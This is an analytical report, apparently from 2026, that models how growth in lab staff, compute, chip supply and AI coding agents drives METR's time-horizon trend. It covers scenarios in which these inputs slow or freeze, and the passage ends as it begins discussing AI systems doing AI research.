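Headcount at the frontier laboratories has roughly doubled or tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues report yearly growth of 2-fold to 3-fold for 2023–2025, and Ho and Whitfill used 2.3-fold for OpenAI. Some other estimates are lower. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold for OpenAI.

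The counts differ partly because they cover different jobs at different companies. Epoch AI notes that its figure for Google covers only the main AI division, so it may leave out support jobs that OpenAI's own employees do, and that some companies outsource work that others keep in-house. If the elasticity of research input to staff is about a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, using 1.6-fold staff growth instead of 2.3-fold lowers the growth rate of research input only from 1.15 to 1.03 a year. These average rates can't show whether hiring is slowing, but *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* forecasts no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

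### Research compute

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power. Electric capacity roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

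The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell from roughly three-quarters in 2024 to a little over half in 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold rise, while its total compute bill rose from about $7 billion to $16 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the cost of running models for users quadrupled in 2025. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so OpenAI's research compute grew about 2.3-fold in 2025. Ho and Whitfill's 3.7-fold figure, based on total spending for 2022–2025, may overstate the growth of research compute.

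Within research, experiments take most of the compute. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute, with the research figure being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Assuming the cost was spread over two years, Epoch AI put research compute at $2 billion for 2024 and the total at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the total. That leaves about 90% for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

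The 10% is rough because the reports rely on investor documents from September 2024, which projected the last quarter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of every range, the model would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that find similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models.

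Final training runs are also a poor measure of how research compute changes over time. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

Spending has since accelerated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

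### The world's supply of chips

The laboratories are growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI data published in October 2026. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

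These figures cover only new chips, but research uses the whole installed stock. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and, by a slightly different measure, grew 2.6-fold in the latest year on record. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute only if the laboratory takes a larger share of that stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI example, they start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry can expand the world's stock. Continued fourfold growth would then require worldwide spending on AI chips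 and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### AI agents inside the laboratories

The fastest-growing input is internal coding inference, meaning a company's own models writing code for its staff, and it was negligible until recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for this had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing this fast for long. In October, though, Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, was still doubling about every month.

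OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they supplied 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day. Agent workdays are not equivalent to human ones, because high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown, and says that compute may become a more important limit.

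Even a small input can matter if it grows this fast. A 100-fold rise in six months is a logarithmic growth rate of 9.2 a year. If coding inference took 5% of research spending, a hypothetical share, it would add 0.46 a year to the growth of research input. Ho and Whitfill put that growth at 1.15 a year without coding inference. Cunningham and colleagues leave coding inference out of their calibration because companies don't publish its share of spending.

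| Input | Growth | Is it slowing? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 1.4-fold to 3-fold a year | No clear sign |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4-fold a year, 2023–2025 | Not yet, since planned spending triples in 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on research compute | 1.8-fold in 2025 | It slowed in 2025, but OpenAI plans a large rise in 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Yes, from about 6-fold in 2023 |
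| Coding inference as a share of OpenAI's research compute | 100-fold in six months | No, but it must |

### Finance, power and local opposition

Lenders have so far been willing to pay for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows a $50 billion construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt. Of this, $34.5 billion is for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease. The chip supplier Broadcom has promised to absorb most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

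Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The case covers one company during an extraordinary rise in its revenue, to more than $47 billion by May 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue also tripled in a year, to over $40 billion. If sales slowed, the next loans would be harder to get. The large cloud companies also rely increasingly on borrowing for further growth, because their capital spending is catching up with the cash they generate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

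Power constraints already contribute to the slowdown in OpenAI's planned growth. It expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Sites with a large grid connection and permits are scarce, and Anthropic's suppliers got around this by building in five places at once with several developers.

Local opposition has delayed some projects but has not yet reduced total supply much. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist* as reporting that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local protests in the first three months of 2026, and that cancelled projects totalled $85 billion over three years. That $85 billion is less than a tenth of one year's worldwide AI investment at the 2026 rate. Cancellations would have to become far more common to slow compute growth on their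 own, though they add to the shortage of sites with power.

### A model with compute as the only input

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used the growth of compute to forecast METR's time horizon. They rely on the assumption introduced earlier that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and they don't specify the curve that connects the two.

Whitfill and colleagues next assume that algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's idea production function with experimental compute as its only input, which leaves out both staff and AI agents. This is reasonable if researchers have more ideas than compute to test them. They acknowledge that it rules out by construction a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up research without any extra hardware. They also assume that final training runs and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so both grow at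 the same rate as the total.

Deriving the result then takes three steps. The first is to multiply the elasticity by the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, using the formula from the first section.

In balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the rate of its input, which here is experimental compute. Since training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, that rate is a common factor:

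growth rate of the time horizon = elasticity × (1 + r) × growth rate of research compute

Finally, they argue from the historical record that the horizon is a power of effective compute. Both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, so the elasticity must have been constant too, which is possible only under a power law. If that law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

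Compute counts twice in this formula because it is used both for larger training runs and for the experiments that improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.454 and take r to be 0.95 from Ho and Whitfill, so each extra 1% of research compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.89%. With compute growing at a rate of 1.3 a year, the horizon doubles every 7.2 months, almost exactly METR's original trend. The match is encouraging, but both parameters are uncertain enough that its closeness is partly luck.

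Leaving staff out of the model changes its results fairly little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff as a second input that grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give staff an exponent of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, who used 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff. This mix-up makes little difference. With compute growing at a rate of 1.3 a year before the slowdown, the reduction is 43% with their exponent and 47% with the original one. If staff grow 2.3-fold a year, the reductions are 38% and 44%, respectively.

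The assumption of constant shares is weaker. Whitfill and colleagues show that the error is zero if training and experimental compute grow equally fast, or if experimental compute is r times as large as training compute. They call both conditions plausible. If r is 0.95, the second condition requires a nearly even split, but OpenAI's split in 2024 was nine to one. The formula therefore depends on equal growth, and that condition did not hold when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If training compute grew at 1.0 a year and experimental compute at 1.3, the formula would overstate the horizon's growth by about a tenth.

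Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to a change in compute, because they expect the real adjustment to take only months. The speed of adjustment depends on λ, the duplication parameter. If compute growth fell from 1.3 to 0.65 a year, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would take about 13 months to get halfway to its new value with a λ of 1, and nearly three years with the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish. With a low λ, the early years of a slowdown would be milder than the forecast implies.

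### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the horizon is a power of effective compute, models that use the same algorithms and differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line in a log-log plot of horizon against training compute. Model families with different algorithms should have lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built by nearly the same method.

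They inferred most of the horizons from the models' scores on standard benchmarks. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (the partial R²).

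The points levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same collection of text, so the largest model had too little text for its size and wasted some of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that gives a model's error from its size and amount of training text. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error, and the R² rose to 0.949. An elasticity of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and that doubling the horizon through scale alone takes 4.6 times the compute.

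The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the high R² overstates the evidence. The 30 points come from only two model families, and each model appears once per benchmark. Any steadily rising relationship would have a fairly high R² over such a wide range. A curve that flattens at the top fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The test also covers only half of the forecasting model. Comparing AI models built with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute is what improves algorithms, which is the assumption that matters most for forecasting a slowdown.

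### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how fast OpenAI's horizon grew relative to its research compute from 2018 to 2025. They then applied that ratio to OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information published in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. On these projections, compute growth follows its historical trend until about 2028 and then slows.

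The forecast horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than under the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings they need come after it begins. If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, a milestone one doubling beyond the start of the slowdown arrives seven months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives three and a half years late. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so when the slowdown begins it has more doublings left to reach a given milestone.

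If the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be much longer. For example, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would rise from two years to seven.

### The forecast against 2026

OpenAI's compute spending plan has roughly doubled since Whitfill and colleagues used it, though the reported totals may not all cover the same costs. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported more than $150 billion of computing costs for 2025–2030, while The Information reported $350 billion in its headline. By February 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reported about $600 billion by 2030, and The Decoder reported $665 billion. Later in the year, OODA Loop (2026) reported about $750 billion.

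The model depends on the growth rate of compute, so a larger spending total matters only if it changes how fast compute grows. The Decoder reports planned training costs of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030. That leaves some $340 billion for the last three years, which implies growth of only about 30% a year from 2028. Growth under the larger plan therefore still slows, after a much steeper start in which spending roughly doubles in 2027.

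The next table applies the method of Whitfill and colleagues to these newer figures. It divides the horizon's past growth rate by the past growth rate of OpenAI's compute (1.3), then multiplies the result by the planned growth rate of that compute. One column uses METR's original doubling time of seven months, and the other uses the 131 days that METR measured for models since 2023. Computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year throughout. The last row uses the growth rate of chip sales instead of OpenAI's plans.

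| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in compute | Doubling time, from the 7-month trend | Doubling time, from the 131-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.6-fold | 4.6-fold | 5.9 months | 3.7 months |
| 2027 | 2.0-fold | 2.6-fold | 9.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 2028–2030 | 1.3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year | 17 months | 11 months |
| At the growth rate of chip sales | – | 2.5-fold a year | 9.9 months | 6.1 months |

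The 2026 row compares planned training costs with an estimate of 2025 R&D compute, and the two may not be exactly comparable. Using OpenAI's total compute bill instead, which triples, gives 6.5 and 4.0 months.

The time horizon has already grown faster than forecast. Starting from GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach one work week around the start of 2028, or about 2030 with the forecast slowdown. GPT-6 Astra had reached it by November 2026, and METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At the ratio between horizon and compute that held until 2025, a doubling time that short would require compute to grow more than 12-fold a year, roughly three times the growth OpenAI planned.

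Since 2023, the horizon has grown faster relative to compute than it did before. If that higher ratio holds, the compute growth planned for 2026 implies a horizon doubling time of 3.7 months, very close to what METR found. Horizon growth may therefore still be proportional to compute growth. But under a power law the ratio should not have changed, so something besides compute must have sped up progress. One candidate is reasoning models, the first of which brought a large one-time gain. METR's choice of tasks also accounts for some of the change. The compute-based model leaves out AI agents, which were doing much of the coding at OpenAI by 2026, and their effect on the pace of research is a separate problem.

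A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond one week. Under the newer plans, counting from the end of 2026, it would arrive around the end of 2027 with the higher ratio and in early 2029 with the lower one, well before the forecast of 2033. In both columns, though, the doubling time in 2028–2030 is about three times as long as in 2026. OpenAI's plans for distant years are weak evidence for such a severe slowdown, because the company has raised them at each recent revision. The supply of chips is a firmer constraint. If the laboratories run out of other companies' compute to take over and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the model gives a doubling time of six to ten months.

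## What the estimates imply for AI doubling times if inputs slow or stop growing

The compute-based forecast needed only r because it assumed research inputs keep growing, even if more slowly. If they stop growing, the result depends on λ and β separately. The best-measured values of β come from other fields, so it matters whether estimates for the American economy or the chip industry apply to AI. These calculations exclude research done by AI systems.

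### Borrowing r from other fields

A value of r borrowed from outside AI can be tested by checking whether it predicts AI's past progress. In balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as research input. Tadepalli estimates the growth rate of research input at frontier laboratories at 0.86 a year counting only staff, and 1.15 counting experimental compute as well. With the American economy's r of 0.32, the staff-only rate gives 0.32 × 0.86 = 0.28 a year, or 1.3-fold growth in efficiency each year. The table repeats the calculation for other fields, using the values of β that Bloom and colleagues estimated with λ set to 1.

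| Field that supplies r | r | Predicted efficiency growth, staff only | Predicted efficiency growth, staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seed research | 0.14 | 1.1-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
| American economy | 0.32 | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Listed firms, sales | 0.9 | 2.2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Computer chips | 5 | 74-fold | about 310-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency is often estimated to grow about threefold a year. Even the outlying estimates (1.57-fold and 20-fold) lie between the growth rates predicted using the r for the economy and the r for chips, so neither r applies to AI algorithms. The r for listed firms gives the closest prediction, but probably by coincidence, since a manufacturer's sales have no connection to the compute needed to train a language model.

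The same test is less decisive for the time horizon, because larger training runs lengthen the horizon directly, whatever r is. With OpenAI's compute growing at 1.3 a year, the formula from the compute-based forecast gives a horizon doubling time of about 11 months for the economy's r and a little over two months for the chip industry's. METR's original estimate of seven months and its more recent estimate of 3.6 months both fall within this range.

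Whether the chip industry's r fails for AI depends partly on how one counts research input. Bloom and colleagues counted the research of a whole industry, whereas the AI figures cover a few fast-growing companies. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that input, the chip industry's r predicts 2.8-fold growth in efficiency, almost exactly the usual estimate. But the chip figures count everything that research budgets pay for, including equipment. A comparable count for AI would include compute, so the input would grow much faster and the prediction would again be far too high.

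In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill question whether Jones's model fits AI research, even with the right parameters. Jones wrote it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas AI research inputs have more than doubled every year.

### How β depends on the units

A borrowed β is even less useful than a borrowed r, because its value depends on the scale for measuring technology. Suppose that B measures the same technology as A and equals A^k. The logarithmic growth rate of B is then k times that of A, and substituting into Jones's equation gives:

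g_B = k · g_A = k · θ · I^λ · A^−β = k · θ · I^λ · B^−(β/k)

The equation for B has the same form as the one for A, but with β/k in place of β. The duplication parameter λ does not change, so the returns to research become k · r.

With the elasticity of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the time horizon is roughly proportional to the square root of algorithmic efficiency if training compute stays fixed. That makes k about ½ and the horizon's β about twice that of efficiency.

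The American economy's β of 3.1 cannot be converted to either measure, because nobody knows what power, if any, connects the economy's productivity to them. Applying it directly to the horizon would imply that, after inputs stop growing, each doubling of the horizon takes 8.6 times as long as the one before (2^3.1). Applying it to algorithmic efficiency would imply that each takes 74 times as long (2^6.2).

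The product β · g_A, however, is the same on every scale, because β is divided by k and the growth rate is multiplied by it. In balanced growth this product equals λ · g_I. Since the growth rate of a technology falls by half 1/(β · g0) after research input freezes, the time it takes is also:

1 / (λ · g_I)

Here g_I is the growth rate of research input before the freeze. If that was 1.15 a year, the rate of algorithmic progress halves after about 10 months with λ at 1, 21 months with λ at 0.5, and 27 months with the λ of 0.39 estimated for the chess engine Stockfish. A forecaster can estimate g_I and λ from data on AI, without relying on a β estimated for corn or national income. The shortcut assumes that AI research was in balanced growth before the freeze, which is uncertain.

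### If all inputs grow half as fast

The scenarios that follow share a simple baseline. The horizon is the square root of effective compute, r is 1, and research input and training compute grow at the same rate g. The horizon's growth rate is then:

½ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency) = ½ × (g + g) = g

Everything therefore doubles as fast as the horizon. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, g is 1.19 a year, a 3.3-fold annual increase, which is close to the measured growth of research inputs. With the 131-day (4.3-month) doubling time METR found for models since 2023, g is 1.93, a 6.9-fold annual increase, which is faster than OpenAI's staff or compute grew.

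If the growth rates of all inputs halve, the growth rate of efficiency eventually halves too, since it is r times the growth rate of research input. The horizon's growth rate then also halves, so its doubling time doubles from 7 months to 14, or from 131 days to 262 (8.6 months). This holds for any constant values of β, λ, r and the elasticity, because they multiply the growth rate by the same amount before and after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues note that growth in staff and compute might well slow together, because the same investment pays for both.

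Growth in training compute halves on the first day, but efficiency is still growing at its old rate, so the horizon's growth rate immediately falls by a quarter. The rest of the slowdown follows as algorithmic progress adjusts, and how long that takes depends on λ.

| Time since the slowdown | 7-month start, λ = 1 | 7-month start, λ = 0.5 | 131-day start, λ = 1 | 131-day start, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
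| Just before | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| First day | 9.3 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 11.8 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 12.8 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 years | 13.8 | 13.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Eventually | 14.0 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

With the seven-month start, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency gets halfway to its new value in 14 months if λ is 1 and in 28 months if λ is 0.5. In either case, most of the effect on the horizon arrives within a year, because much of it comes from training compute. The slowdown would show up later in released models than in the table, since a company needs time to turn new compute into algorithms and a finished model.

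A halving is mild compared with some plausible slowdowns. If a company holds its headcount and its spending on compute flat, its compute still grows at 0.26 a year, because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. With the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill give compute, research input grows at 0.67 × 0.26 = 0.18. The horizon's growth rate eventually settles at ½ × (0.26 + 0.18) = 0.22, a doubling time of a little over three years. A frozen budget therefore slows progress drastically, but doubling times do not lengthen without limit as long as hardware keeps improving.

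### If research stops growing but training runs do not

In a second scenario, a company stops adding researchers and experimental compute but keeps enlarging its final training runs. Growth in algorithmic efficiency then falls towards zero while training compute contributes as much as before, so the horizon's growth rate falls from ½ × (g + g) towards ½ × g. In general, if research input and training compute had been growing at the same rate, the doubling time rises by at most a factor of 1 + r.

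If r is 1, the doubling time again rises toward a limit of 14 months if it starts at seven months, and 8.6 months if it starts at 131 days. It rises slowly. Starting from seven months with λ at 1, it reaches 9.6 months after one year, 10.8 after two and 12.2 after five. With λ at 0.5, it reaches 8.6, 9.6 and 11.2 months. β affects how quickly the doubling time rises but not its limit.

The factor of 1 + r assumes that research input and training compute grew equally fast. A more direct calculation uses s, the share of the horizon's past growth that came from better algorithms. Losing that share would multiply the doubling time by 1/(1 − s). Using the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli puts s at 46%, with a range from 31% to 71%. The doubling time would then rise from 7 months to at most 13, with a range from 10 to 24. Two other ways of splitting the growth give shares of 40%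 and 52%, so a factor of about 2 is a reasonable guess.

If training runs instead stop getting larger while research keeps growing, the doubling time rises by a factor of 1/s, from 7 months to about 15. The slowdown is immediate because there is no stock of past research to delay it. OpenAI may have been in this position briefly when it trained GPT-5.

Companies probably could not keep up the second scenario for long. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If compute for final runs grew 3.3-fold a year while compute for experiments stayed constant, a company with that split would within two years use more for final runs than for experiments. Its researchers would be testing ideas at an ever smaller fraction of the scale at which the ideas have to work, so the company would have an obvious reason to move some compute back to experiments.

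### If everything stops growing

If research inputs and training compute both stop growing, the horizon can grow only through better algorithms, and algorithmic progress slows over time. Because the horizon grows as the square root of effective compute, algorithmic efficiency must rise fourfold for the horizon to double once and 16-fold for it to double twice.

With constant input, the exact solution of Jones's model is (A/A0)^β = 1 + β · g0 · t. In the baseline, the old horizon doubling time T is 0.693/g0. Setting A/A0 to 4 and solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

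t = (4^β − 1) / (β · g0) = T × (4^β − 1) / (0.693 · β)

If λ and β are both 1, A^β must rise from 1 to 4 for the first doubling, which takes 3/0.693 = 4.3 times as long as a doubling did before the freeze. For the second, A^β must rise from 4 to 16, an increase four times as large, so it takes 17.3 times as long as a pre-freeze doubling. If λ and β are both 0.5, A^β only has to rise from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, and the two doublings take 2.9 and 5.8 times as long as a pre-freeze doubling.

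| λ and β | Doubling after the freeze | In old doubling times | From 7 months | From 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 4.3 | 30 months | 19 months |
| 1 | Second | 17.3 | 121 months | 75 months |
| 0.5 | First | 2.9 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | Second | 5.8 | 40 months | 25 months |

Starting from the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the first two doublings would take 16 and 62 months if λ and β are both 1, and 10 and 21 months if both are 0.5.

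A horizon of one work week would grow 380-fold in five years on the seven-month trend, to more than seven years of work. After a freeze, it would reach only 2.6 weeks in that time if λ and β are 1, and four weeks if they are 0.5. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, with constant research input, a technology grows linearly with time when φ is 0 and as the square of time when φ is ½. Because the horizon is roughly the square root of efficiency, it grows as the square root of time when φ is 0 and linearly when φ is ½.

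The results in months are less certain for the 131-day start because the baseline attributes the faster trend to faster growth in compute and algorithms than was measured. The horizon may instead have become more responsive to effective compute. If research input, training compute and efficiency all grew at 1.15 a year, an elasticity of 0.84 would produce the 131-day trend. Efficiency would then need to rise only 2.3-fold for each doubling of the horizon. With λ and β at 1, the first two doublings after a freeze would take 13 and 31 months, instead of 19 and 75.

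Rounding has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. With the measured elasticity of 0.454 and efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, the first doubling takes 39 months if β is 1 and 25 months if β is 0.5, compared with 30 and 20 months in the table.

A company with frozen compute could still shift some of it from experiments to the final training run. If a company with OpenAI's 2024 split raised the share of compute going to final runs from a tenth to a half, those runs would be five times as large, which would lengthen the horizon 2.2-fold, or slightly more than one doubling. Experimental compute would fall by 44%. If experimental compute were the only research input, research would slow by 44% with λ at 1 and by 25% with λ at 0.5. The company could make this shift only once, and its progress would be slower afterwards.

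### Why r does not settle the frozen case

Both pairs of λ and β in the table above have an r of 1, so they fit a smooth history of AI progress equally well. The second doubling after inputs stop growing takes ten years with one pair and a little over three with the other.

The next table shows how strongly the frozen case depends on β by applying the values for chips and for the American economy directly to algorithmic efficiency. This is not really justified, because β depends on the units used.

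| β | Source of the value | Each doubling of efficiency takes longer by | Each doubling of the horizon takes longer by | First horizon doubling, from 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Computer chips | 1.15 times | 1.3 times | 16 months |
| 1 | r = 1 with λ = 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 30 months |
| 3.1 | American economy | 8.6 times | 74 times | 20 years |

Even with β at 0.2, the first doubling takes more than twice as long as before, because half of the horizon's growth came from training compute and that half stops immediately. In the last row, the second doubling would take more than 1,400 years.

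The last row is very unlikely to describe AI. If r is about 1 and β is 3.1, λ must also be about 3.1, so doubling the research input would make progress more than eight times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be at most 1. If λ is at most 1 and r is at least 0.4, the lowest estimate from the AI data, β is at most 2.5. A β of 0.2 with an r of 1 requires a λ of 0.2, so doubling the research input would speed up progress by only 15%. A λ of 0.2 is low, but less strange than 3.1.

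Forecasters need an estimate of λ, and most available estimates are below 1. With an r of 1, Stockfish's λ of 0.39 implies that the first doubling after a freeze takes 19 months and the second takes 32. Fort and colleagues' estimates for American firms, which relate research spending to patents, rise from about 0.26 to 0.48. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes a value of 0.5 for the same kind of exponent, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. This is a modelling choice rather than new evidence, but it shows that people now use 0.5 for AI. Chess engines and patents are both distant from training language models, but these estimates favour the milder of the two freezes.

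If λ is low, a freeze in research inputs does less harm because past increases achieved little, but a company also gains little by adding more. Ho and Whitfill point to a related weakness in Jones's equation, which has no upper limit on how much research can happen at once. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to wait for others. If AI laboratories are already near such a limit, the last few doublings of their inputs achieved less than the equation implies, and an end to input growth would slow progress less.

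Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much the budgets affect their output. This would measure the effect directly, which isn't possible with the historical record. Because each team would work separately, the experiment would not capture duplication between companies, so the λ for the industry could be lower than the experimental estimate.

### When efficiency gains depend on scale

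All of these scenarios attribute growth in algorithmic efficiency to research alone. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with older designs suggests that larger training runs produced about 0.49 of the usual 1.1 a year, which leaves 0.61 for research. Erdil and colleagues describe one way that scale contributes to efficiency growth in software generally, which is when a new algorithm reduces how fast the computation needed grows with problem size.

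If research freezes while training runs keep growing at 1.41 a year, the 0.49 a year of gains that does not come from research continues. A doubling time that starts at seven months then rises to at most 9.2 months. At the same growth rates, it would rise to 12.5 months if all the gains came from research.

If all inputs stop growing, progress slows much more under scale dependence. The 0.49 from scale dependence disappears immediately, along with the growth in training compute, and the doubling time jumps to 29 months instead of 16. Later progress also slows more sharply because research explains a smaller part of past efficiency growth, which makes r about 0.5 instead of 1 and β nearly twice as large for any given λ. The first doubling of the horizon takes about 13 years instead of three if λ is 1, and about five years instead of two if λ is 0.5.

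These longer times rest on the extrapolation from small LSTM models to the scale of 2023, and they may also count the effect of scale twice. Whitfill and colleagues measured their elasticity on models that share a recipe and differ in size, so it should already include any extra benefit that the recipe gets from scale. They divide the horizon's growth by this elasticity and subtract the growth of training compute, which gives algorithmic progress of 1.27 a year (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 3.61). On this measure, research accounts for all of the 1.27, so the figure needs no correction for scale.

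One of Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency growth, 0.09 a year, counts only the gains that help equally at every scale. This is the most extreme reading of the scale evidence, and it is too pessimistic for a freeze in inputs. A freeze would hold training runs at their current size, which is already very large, and a new discovery as valuable as the Transformer would still improve efficiency at that size. Laboratories would lose the further gains from applying old discoveries at larger scale, along with any ideas that only larger experiments could reveal.

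## What changes when AI systems do AI research

The main objection to forecasts of longer doubling times is that better AI adds to research input, so that input could keep growing after a company stops adding staff and computers. Jones's equation can include this effect, and the result depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1.

### When research input grows with the technology

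In the extreme case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count the AI workforce as the compute available for running models, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute that one AI researcher uses. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers. Research input I is then proportional to the level of technology A, and the growth equation becomes:

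g_A = g0 · (A/A0)^(λ − β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With frozen research input, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. AI labour therefore has the same effect as lowering the difficulty parameter from β to β − λ.

If r is below 1, meaning β is larger than λ, doubling times still lengthen, but more slowly than without AI labour. If r is 1, the doubling time stays constant without any new staff or chips. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Tadepalli uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that sustains itself while compute and human labour stay fixed.

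The table sets λ to 0.5 and measures time in units of the doubling time before the freeze. Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold.

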